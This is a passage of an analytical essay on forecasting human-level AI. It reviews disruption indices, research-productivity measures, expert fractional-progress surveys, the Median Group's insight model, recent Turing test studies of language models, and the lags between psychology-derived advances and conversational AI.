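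In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for millions of papers and reported that it had fallen in every broad field. In the social sciences the average fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the number of other papers grew. For a forecaster who thinks AI depends on a few breakthroughs, the number of highly disruptive papers matters more than the average.

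Holst and colleagues argued that bad records had caused the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries became rarer as record-keeping improved, which would lower the average even if science had not changed. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers listed without references and found that 93 did have them. When they removed papers with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared.

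Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. They also applied the critics' statistical model to their own original data and still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is close to the difference between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

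*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. Holst and his co-authors maintain that most of the decline disappears once the data are corrected, according to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that the decline remains large. Both can be right, because a fall of 0.082 is statistically solid but less than a quarter of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 that the 2023 study reported for the physical and social sciences. The critics have also become more cautious. Their 2024 title called the artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while their 2026 title, as quoted in Park, Leahey and Funk's *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026), claims only a partial effect.

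*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the paper's co-authors, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so the studies are not 105 independent confirmations. One study found a decline in the social sciences between 1997 and 2017 and confirmed it with measures based on the papers' text. The listed results for psychology alone are mixed.

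The studies of AI in the same list are a useful check on the index, because we now know that AI was advancing quickly. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, but another found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020. A forecaster who relied on the patents would have concluded that the field was maturing just before language models began to improve rapidly.

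*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) argues that a paper's score depends on whether it displaces the most-cited work in its reference list, not on the list's length. This answers the complaint that longer lists alone lower scores. It also shows that the index has little to do with usefulness. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which gave chemists and materials scientists a standard way to calculate how electrons behave, scores −0.22. Someone who searched for high scores to find methods that engineers can use would have missed Kohn and Sham's paper.

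### Output per researcher

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips, by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that in the US economy as a whole, the number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

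Bloom and colleagues gave no figure for psychology, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. In medicine they could count the years of life that research had saved, but psychology has no comparable output. The number of papers is a poor substitute, especially now that AI has made them much easier to write.

Even where a field's research productivity has been measured, a low figure does not mean that the field is advancing slowly, because the growth of its output is productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips came to require 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, but the industry hired them, and the doublings continued. A forecaster who looked only at productivity would have expected chips to stagnate. Similarly, even if someone showed that each psychologist was discovering less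 every year, a forecast of progress in psychology would also need an estimate of the future number of psychologists.

### Opposite verdicts on one decade

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2018 gives machines a 20 per cent chance of human-level conversation within ten years, and wants to adjust this for a decade of progress in psychology. She could measure that progress by either replication or disruption, using figures published later. She puts the chance of seeing progress at 95 per cent if such a machine is near and building it depends on the science, and at 50 per cent otherwise, as in the earlier table of routes.

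| Measure | Reading for about 2008–2018 | Forecast if every near-term machine needs the science | Forecast if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication in psychology | Up, from 36% to 49% | 32% | 21% |
| Disruption in the social sciences | Down | 2% | 19% |

Neither reading is secure, because the two replication rates come from different kinds of samples and the fall in disruption was measured across the social sciences as a whole. A forecaster who took the measures at face value and thought psychology indispensable to AI would arrive at either 32 per cent or 2 per cent, depending on which measure she used. If she thought that only one machine in ten would need psychology, the choice of measure would change her forecast by two or three percentage points. She would therefore do better to work out whether AI needs psychology than to look for the best measure of progress in psychology.

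Language models passed five-minute Turing tests about six years later, so 32 per cent looks better in hindsight than 2 per cent. That was luck, because nobody used psychology's more reliable findings to build the models.

### Predicting what people do

The measure closest to the original question is how well a model predicts human behaviour, because a machine that talks like a person has to respond as a person would. In July 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and wrote out every experiment in plain English. The tasks included gambling, memory and learning by trial and error. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1, training it further on these transcripts to predict each person's next choice.

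Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. On a suitable average, Centaur scored about 64 per cent, and the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored about 57 per cent. Centaur scored higher in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added an extra option, or gave it a kind of task that was not in its training data. No model could score 100 per cent, because people given the same choice twice do not always choose the same way.

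Without any fine-tuning, Llama scored about 56 per cent, almost as well as the specialised models. Its training text presumably included a good deal about psychology experiments, which would have given it some prior knowledge of them. Even so, training on ordinary text had brought it nearly level with models based on decades of work on theories of particular tasks.

Critics doubted that Centaur works as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat as many as 256 digits from memory, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with one telling it to give a particular answer. Centaur often still chose what people had chosen in the original experiment, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the answers and was not using the instructions. These results are good evidence against treating Centaur as a theory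 of the mind. They count less against its ability to predict behaviour in the experiments it was trained on, which is what the scores measure.

Centaur's accurate predictions also don't explain how people choose, since nobody can derive a theory of choice by inspecting its 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues tried to use Centaur indirectly to find an explanation for one experiment, in which people chose between two products based on experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple model of the task did not, and used them to correct the simple model. The corrected model predicted choices about as well as Centaur, and a person could understand it. This is progress in explanation, though so far for a single task.

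A high score on this measure could not have given early warning of machines that can converse, because Centaur was made from a language model that already could. Someone who decided in 2015 to wait for psychologists to predict behaviour across their whole subject would have been waiting for a result that depended on such a machine already existing.

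## Extrapolating from progress within computer science

AI is a branch of computer science, so forecasters who measure progress in the field don't need to ask whether AI will depend on it. They still have to turn that progress into a date. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability. In 2018 the Median Group, a non-profit research group, listed the past insights behind AI and built a model in which users guess what share of the necessary insights the list contains. Both methods estimate what fraction of the necessary progress has been made and assume that the rest will come at the same pace.

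### Hanson's question

Hanson worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993 and returned to one of the field's conferences in 2012. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 per cent of its sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research on probability in AI, the area he knew best, had in twenty years covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

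Over the next five years he put the question to researchers he met at talks and workshops. He asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can define a field by whatever went well. Project Hindsight and TRACES had no such safeguard against selecting successes.

The table gives the answers collected in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, with the time that each implies at a constant rate.

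| Subfield | Expert and year | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Probability in AI | Conference veterans, 2012 | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
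| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Early vision in humans | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
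| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016 | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |

In 2014, Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, agreed with Cardie about language. He thought speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that the field still had far to go in answering deeper questions.

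If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, then at a constant rate:

**years left = T × (1 − f) / f**

The middle of Hanson's range is 7.5 per cent of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years. At that rate, the remaining 92.5 per cent would take 20 × 0.925 / 0.075, or about 247 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least one century away, and possibly many.

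The result is very sensitive to f when f is small. An answer of 5 per cent implies 380 years and an answer of 10 per cent implies 180, a difference of 200 years. Between 40 and 45 per cent, the difference is less than six years. Experts probably cannot reliably tell 5 per cent from 10 when nobody has built the system that defines the end of the scale.

### A larger survey with much shorter answers

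In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question. It asked them to consider the distance between where their area was when they started working in it and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at the tasks studied in the area. They then estimated what fraction of that distance the area had covered by the time of the survey.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, written mainly by Asya Bergal in 2020, extrapolates 107 of these answers in the way Hanson suggested. It leaves out answers of 100 per cent or more and assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

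| Answers | Median years left, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all answers | 36 |
| Broad answers (machine learning or deep learning as a whole) | 32 |
| Narrow answers (such as robotics or language) | 44 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 24 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 86 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 142 |

When AI Impacts sent Hanson the comparison, he suggested that respondents' experience might explain the difference. He had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and he wanted to see the 2016 answers limited in the same way. Limiting them this way raised the median from 36 years to 142. Only eight people had been in their field that long, but the pattern across all three experience groups supports his explanation.

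An expert's years of experience would affect the estimate if progress had been speeding up. Suppose that a field's yearly progress doubles every five years and that in 2016 the field is 20 years from human level. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen about 6 per cent of the distance covered, so the formula implies another 320 years. A colleague who joined in 2011 has seen about 3 per cent covered in five years, which implies another 150. Both estimates are far too long, and the first is worse because it averages in the slow early years. The first researcher's 6 per cent is also close to the typical answer in Hanson's survey, so an expert could correctly give that answer when human level was only 20 years away.

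In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. AI Impacts counted the views of nine of Hanson's experts, of whom four saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that people might switch scales between the two questions. A researcher who thinks of steady exponential growth as normal may say that progress is not accelerating even though each year's progress is bigger than the last.

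The surveys also covered different subjects. The 2016 survey went only to machine learning researchers, so it missed knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, where Hanson's experts had seen slow progress. It defined the goal as human-level performance on the tasks that researchers in an area study. A speech recognition specialist might think software was close to transcribing as well as a person but far from understanding what it transcribed, and her answer would depend on which of these she took to be the goal.

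Hanson's conversational method may also have influenced the answers. Grace pointed out that they matched his own opinion, and that he might somehow inspire modesty or agreement in the people he talked to. She also considered that the fractions might mean nothing because the question was too hard.

The gap between broad and narrow answers supports that last suspicion. Machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before most of its parts do, yet the broad answers imply a date twelve years earlier. People who considered the whole field probably didn't base their estimates on its individual parts.

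Respondents to the 2016 survey also directly estimated the number of years until there was an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 40 years, or 2056, the same date Bergal got by extrapolating the fractions. This agreement is only limited support for the extrapolation, because other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent results, and one subgroup's fractions would have put the date in 2162.

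### What happened in language

If progress continued at a constant rate, Cardie's answer would imply human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's would imply it in 2196. Language models passed five-minute Turing tests in about 2025. They also translate, summarise documents and answer questions. These were among the main problems in language processing when Cardie's twenty years began, so this success doesn't depend on redefining the field afterwards.

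If 2025 is the right date, the field covered the 80 per cent that Cardie thought remained in twelve years, nearly seven times as fast as before. By Kautz's estimate, it covered the remaining 90 per cent in nine years, twenty times as fast as before. Even if machines first hold their own against determined judges in 2029, as Kurzweil needs them to, the remaining progress will have taken 16 years instead of the 80 implied by Cardie's estimate.

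Kautz had said that progress had noticeably accelerated in the previous five years. That remark was a better guide to the next decade than his 10 per cent figure, but the formula doesn't account for acceleration.

Researchers who predicted when AI would master a specific language task were much more accurate. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, experts surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that AI would translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. The article judged in 2023 that AI had not quite reached this level, so the forecast was early by years rather than decades.

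### Distance, computing power and separate subfields

Besides assuming a constant rate, experts had to know the total distance, and ability is an unreliable measure of it. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and more than 99 per cent of the history of evolution on Earth had passed before either species appeared. Yet someone who scored animals on language would put the chimpanzee near zero. If building AI is at all similar, researchers can do most of the necessary work while their machines still perform very poorly at the task, and an honest expert will report that they have covered only 5 or 10 per cent of the distance.

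Computing power is a separate problem for the extrapolation. The computation a dollar buys has grown about tenfold every 7.7 years, or roughly 400-fold over the twenty years that Hanson's first experts were looking back on. If that growth helped to produce their 5 per cent, then another 5 per cent every twenty years would require the growth to continue. Over 372 years, it would multiply the computation a dollar buys by about 10⁴⁸. A developer who then spent as much as OpenAI did on GPT-3 could train a model with nearly 10⁷² operations.

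For comparison, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 how much computation it might take to train an AI with human abilities. Her estimates, as summarised by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. The top of the range comes from a high estimate of all the computation that evolution performed in producing the human brain. It is implausible that engineers will need 10²⁰ times more than that. More likely, the experts' fractions would have started to rise much faster long before the 372 years were up.

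This argument does not work against someone who thinks AI is held back by a lack of ideas rather than a lack of computing power. If researchers wouldn't know what to do with unlimited computing power, then hardware growth had little to do with the 5 per cent, and the extrapolation is not absurd. That view was reasonable in 2012, but it is much harder to defend for language now, because developers got much of the improvement by training bigger networks on more text.

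Hanson's survey also treated each subfield as advancing separately. He later estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and he thought a broadly capable AI would take even longer because it would probably need most of them. That reasoning depends on how independently the subfields advance. Suppose an AI needs five subfields, each with a 20 per cent chance of reaching human level within ten years. The chance that all five do so is 0.03 per cent if they advance independently, but 20 per cent if a single method solves either all of them or none.

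Language came closer to the second case. Models trained to predict text could also complete analogies, recall facts, tutor students and explain things in plain words. These abilities belong to at least four other rows of Hanson's table, including those where Hall and Husfeldt had seen less than 1 per cent progress. (Husfeldt may still be right about whether models can accurately explain their own answers.) Success in conversation does not test the robotics answers, since a robot needs hands as well as software.

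Hanson's rule of judging fields as people had once conceived them may have made this harder to see. The rule was good for avoiding selection bias, but a list of the fields of 1992 is organized by problem, so it leaves out a general method that would later work on many of those problems.

### Hanson's defence

Hanson defended the method on the grounds that it takes an outside view. People who estimate when their own project will finish usually focus on its details and are far too optimistic, whereas people who look at how long similar work has taken tend to do better. He thought twenty years of experience in a field was the best available record for this purpose. He also considered a longer period, saying that over thirty years research on probability in AI had if anything slowed down, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

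Forecasters are right to take the outside view, but they have to choose what to hold constant. Hanson assumed a constant rate of progress per year. Someone who instead assumed constant progress per tenfold increase in computing power would also have been taking an outside view, and would have expected much faster progress when spending on AI computing rose sharply in the 2010s.

Hanson did not change his mind when the larger survey and the early language models appeared. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he still put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. He doubted that progress would be "lumpy" enough for it to arrive without much warning. Later, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that brain emulation was a bit more likely than AI based on language models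 to reach human level first. Emulation now looks unlikely to come first, because researchers have mapped so little of a mouse's brain.

His view about warning has held up better, since language models improved publicly over several years. But the warning was much shorter than his survey suggested, because in 2019 the models that would pass a Turing test were about six years away.

Like Allen and Greaves, he was forecasting AI with the full range of human abilities, so language models weaken his case but don't refute it. Of the subfields in the table, language has the clearest outcome, and the method's forecast for it was off by at least sixty years.

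### Counting insights

The Median Group tried to measure progress without asking experts for a percentage of ability. It listed the major technical insights behind AI and the people who discovered them. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the list goes back to Han Dynasty China. To estimate the pace, the group used discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 neural network design that can retain information over a long sequence. It fitted a straight line to the number of these discoveries since 1945, which assumes that insights arrive at a constant rate.

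The line shows how fast people have found insights but not how many AI needs. For that, the user of the model supplies a guess, either by drawing a probability curve directly or by using a Pareto distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the probability that the total is more than k times the number found so far is:

**P(total > k × found) = k^(−a)**

The parameter a represents how optimistic the user is. If her median estimate is that researchers have found half of the insights AI needs, a is 1. If it is a tenth, a is about 0.30. The distribution has a long tail, so there is always some chance that the total is very large. The chance that AI needs more than a hundred times as many insights as people have found is 1 per cent when a is 1 and 25 per cent when a is 0.30.

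Suppose the insights found by 2018 represent 80 years of work at the post-war pace. The probability that AI arrives within t years of 2018 is then 1 − (80 / (80 + t))^a.

| | Middle guess: half found | Middle guess: a tenth found |
|---|---|---|
| AI by 2030 | 13% | 4% |
| AI by 2050 | 29% | 10% |
| AI by 2100 | 51% | 19% |
| Even chance by | 2098 | 2738 |

Both columns use the same historical list, so the 640-year difference comes entirely from the guess about the share, which the list does not support. Epoch AI's summary of the Median Group's model gives 4 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050, 15 per cent by 2100 and a median beyond the year 3000, so the model's settings must have been close to those in the pessimistic column.

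The Pareto distribution also implies that a run of discoveries without AI is a sign that AI is further off, whereas people who argue from precursors usually treat a new discovery as a sign that it is nearer. This is because each insight that doesn't produce AI raises the estimate of how many insights AI needs. With a at 1, the chance that AI arrives in the ten years after 2018 is about 11 per cent. If researchers keep finding insights for another twenty years and AI still hasn't arrived, the chance for the following ten years falls to about 9 per cent.

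The list of breakthroughs depends on who draws it up. When someone asked for an independent list in the forum thread *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, one answer pointed to the Median Group's document, which spans two millennia, as an attempt to record every conceptual breakthrough above a certain significance. Another named just two ideas as the basis of the current boom: an efficient way of calculating how each of a network's parameters affects its errors, and the use of graphics chips. Both lists can be defensible, but extrapolating from them would produce different trend lines.

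Graphics chips are also an awkward case for the model. The Median Group's revised version defines an insight as an advance in understanding that improves what machines can do without using more resources. This version assumes that more computing power, however well people allocate it, will not be enough to keep AI advancing. Using graphics chips was a clever idea, but it mainly made far more computation affordable.

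At the old pace of insights, the list would have grown by about 9 per cent in the seven years to 2025. In that time, conversation programs went from Mitsuku's handwritten rules to models that passed five-minute Turing tests. New ideas contributed, including ways of training models on people's ratings. But GPT-3 used almost the same design as GPT-2 and was more than a hundred times larger, and that step would have counted for almost nothing in the insight-based model.

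The Median Group was forecasting human-level AI, not conversation in particular, and events have not yet contradicted its model, which gave human-level AI a 4 per cent chance by 2030. But the case of language undermines the use of the number of insights to measure how close an ability is. Epoch AI also doubted that the count of insights would keep rising in a straight line. Researchers may already have found the easy ones, which would slow the count, or growing investment may speed it up. When eight of Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them, the insight model got an average of 3 per cent and Cotra's model, which is based on computing power, got 50 per cent.

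Forecasters who extrapolate computing power have also disagreed with one another. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used estimates of the brain's speed to predict human-level AI in 2010, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same approach in about 2000 and, like Kurzweil, predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050. They could measure hardware much better than anyone could count insights, but they still had to guess how much computation human-level AI would require.

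## What came before language models that converse

Language models now pass short Turing tests, so we can work backwards to find which advances came first, in which sciences, and how many years earlier. Counting the years requires a date for the outcome, which depends on how much the tests have established.

### What the models have passed

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most thorough tests, the first of which appeared in a preprint in March 2025. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one she thought was human. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and people paid through the recruitment site Prolific, played 1,023 games, taking turns as judge and human competitor.

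All the language models were told that they were in a Turing test and had to pass for human. Some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges identified each machine, instead of the real person, as the human.

| Machine | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
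| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

Judges who could not tell a machine from a person would identify the machine as the human half the time. The judges in the study chose GPT-4.5 with a persona significantly more often than that, which means it fitted their idea of how a person writes better than the real people did.

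Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling a machine from a person after five minutes. Judges facing GPT-4.5 were right 27 per cent of the time when it had a persona and 64 per cent when it did not, so his forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. But it was never a demanding standard. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of meeting it, as the Prolific judges were right only 73 per cent of the time against it. Some of them chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

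ELIZA's score also suggests that many judges may not have been trying. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) points out that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct answers and did not check that participants understood the task. But careless judging cannot explain GPT-4.5's result. Suppose everyone who chose ELIZA was guessing. Guessers would choose ELIZA half the time, so 46 per cent of judges must have been guessing. If the same share guessed in the other games, the attentive judges would have had to choose GPT-4.5 about 93 per cent of the time to produce its overall score of 73 per cent.

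A stronger objection is that people wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would admit to being one. They concede that the models could not work out for themselves what would seem human, but a newer model apparently could. In May 2026 Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt. They ran the test in Finnish, which models have seen far less of than English, and had preregistered a prediction that the model would fail. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 took the machine for the human and three were undecided.

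### Longer tests and better judges

Testing for human-level conversation requires competent judges, and Kurzweil and Kapor's bet requires two-hour interviews. The five-minute and fifteen-minute games fall far short of that. Rahimov and colleagues tested the effect of a stricter set-up. Judges who talked to a single partner for two minutes recognised a machine 44 per cent of the time, while other judges, who could compare it with a person for five minutes and earned a bonus for being right, did so 71 per cent of the time. However, the study included only 72 games, and its model had one billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than the Llama model that passed Jones and Bergen's tests.

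Other strict tests also used older models. Rahimov and colleagues found that judges with no time limit identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time. A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), also tested older models. It collected 72,191 judgements from 1,916 people on tasks that ranged from captioning pictures to conversation. Most of the conversation judgements came from people reading finished transcripts. According to the study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, these readers correctly labelled 66 per cent of the human speakers but only 47 per cent of the machines. Judges who could ask their own questions identified GPT-3.5 every time. They sometimes missed a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, but less often as the conversation went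 on.

Jones and Bergen answered the complaint about length with a fifteen-minute version, in which players sent nearly three times as many messages and the models still passed. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge was also answering someone else's questions during that time, and the typical judge asked only five. The Finnish study also had so few games that its result is compatible with judges who would be right two-thirds of the time in the long run.

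There is conflicting evidence on whether expertise helps people recognise machines. Jones and Bergen found that judges who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than other judges. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts and found that they were better than other people at recognising machine answers. Neither team tested trained interrogators in hour-long conversations with a current model.

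There are signs that such people would do better. Most judges in Jones and Bergen's games made small talk, but the most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on slang and colloquial grammar were wrong more often than right, while those who probed known weaknesses of language models were more often right. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare written answers to questions about short stories. People were only slightly better than chance at picking the human's answer over GPT-5's, but a simple statistical classifier that used features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two with 92.5 per cent accuracy. The answers did not come from live conversations, but they contained differences that a judge who knew where to look could have used.

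In 1952 Turing said that the jury "should not be expert about machines" (quoted in Rapaport 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). By that standard the models have passed, and 2025 is a reasonable date for it. Nobody has yet shown that they can pass an hours-long test with expert judges. If that takes until 2029, the lags below grow by four years, which hardly matters for those already measured in decades.

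### Predicting the next word

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word, given the words so far. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

**P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …**

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, produced imitation English in 1948 from the probabilities of one word following another. From the 1970s, engineers at IBM used the same idea in speech recognition. They counted how often each word followed the previous two in a large collection of text, and used the counts to choose between words that sounded alike. The method needed no theory of grammar, but it could not use anything said more than two words earlier, and the counts provided little evidence about phrases that were not in the collection.

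Neural networks eventually removed both limits, and they came largely from people studying the mind. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, described the perceptron in *Psychological Review* in 1958. It computed a weighted sum of its inputs and adjusted the weights whenever its answer was wrong. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights could not learn some simple distinctions, and interest faded.

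In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed that networks with several layers could learn useful internal representations through backpropagation. Backpropagation works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. That year Rumelhart and James McClelland also published two volumes that presented such networks as a theory of human thought, an approach called connectionism. Developers still train language models by backpropagation.

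In 1990, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published a paper in *Cognitive Science* that used a method close to how language models are trained today. He trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. He gave it no information about parts of speech, but its internal states came to group nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs.

Psychologists also worked on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais derived vectors from an encyclopedia and used them to answer the synonym questions in a test of English for foreign students. This method got 64 per cent right, about the same as the average applicant to American colleges from a non-English-speaking country. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a network that learned word vectors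 while predicting the next word, so what it learned about one word could help with similar ones. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google developed a way to train vectors quickly on billions of words.

### The transformer and the growth of training

Elman's network read one word at a time and had to store everything it had read in a single internal state. The transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017, instead compares each word with the others in the passage, calculates how relevant each one is, and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. This is called attention, a term from psychology, but Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues developed the mechanism in 2014 to help a translation program find the relevant words in the original sentence, not to model human attention. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, so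 it uses graphics chips much more efficiently.

In January 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for these models. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. With the size of the network and the amount of text chosen well, loss fell smoothly as computation grew:

**loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)**

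Ten times the computation therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The improvement was modest but predictable across many orders of magnitude, which gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Meta used about 15 trillion, and roughly 120 times as much computation, to train the Llama model that later passed the Turing tests. The formula does not predict which abilities will appear at a given loss, so it could not by itself have predicted when models would be able to converse.

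### From animal learning to human ratings

A model trained only to predict text will continue a question with more questions if that is the likely continuation. Developers train it to answer by using examples and people's ratings of its replies. Part of this method comes from experiments on animals.

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. In a simplified form, their rule is:

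**change in expectation = learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)**

A dog that already expects food after a bell learns nothing from another meal, because there is no difference between what it expected and what it got. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, and Andrew Barto extended this idea to cases where the reward comes much later than the action that earned it. Their work became a foundation of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward.

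In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs with rewards learned from human preferences. People compared two examples of behaviour, and a second network learned to give scores that agreed with their choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is:

**P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a very similar model of comparisons in 1927. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and reported in 2022 that people preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to replies from the original 175-billion-parameter model.

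Human ratings clearly helped, but reinforcement learning was not necessary, since Llama 3.1 passed the five-minute and fifteen-minute tests without it. Meta instead used a simpler technique that adjusts the model directly to make preferred replies more probable. This technique keeps the formula for comparisons but omits the methods derived from Rescorla and Wagner's work.

### How long the lags were

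| Advance | Year | Field | Years before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation English from word statistics | 1948 | Mathematics and engineering | 77 |
| Perceptron | 1958 | Psychology | 67 |
| Learning from surprise | 1972 | Psychology | 53 |
| Backpropagation in layered networks | 1986 | Cognitive science and computer science | 39 |
| Network that predicts the next word | 1990 | Cognitive science | 35 |
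| Word vectors that match students on synonyms | 1997 | Psychology | 28 |
| Word vectors from billions of words | 2013 | Computer science | 12 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Computer science | 8 |
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | Computer science | 8 |
| Scaling laws | 2020 | Computer science | 5 |

The advances from psychology and cognitive science came between 28 and 67 years before the models passed, and all the advances from the last 25 years came from computer science. This resembles the pattern in TRACES, where undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before an innovation and directed research continued until much later.

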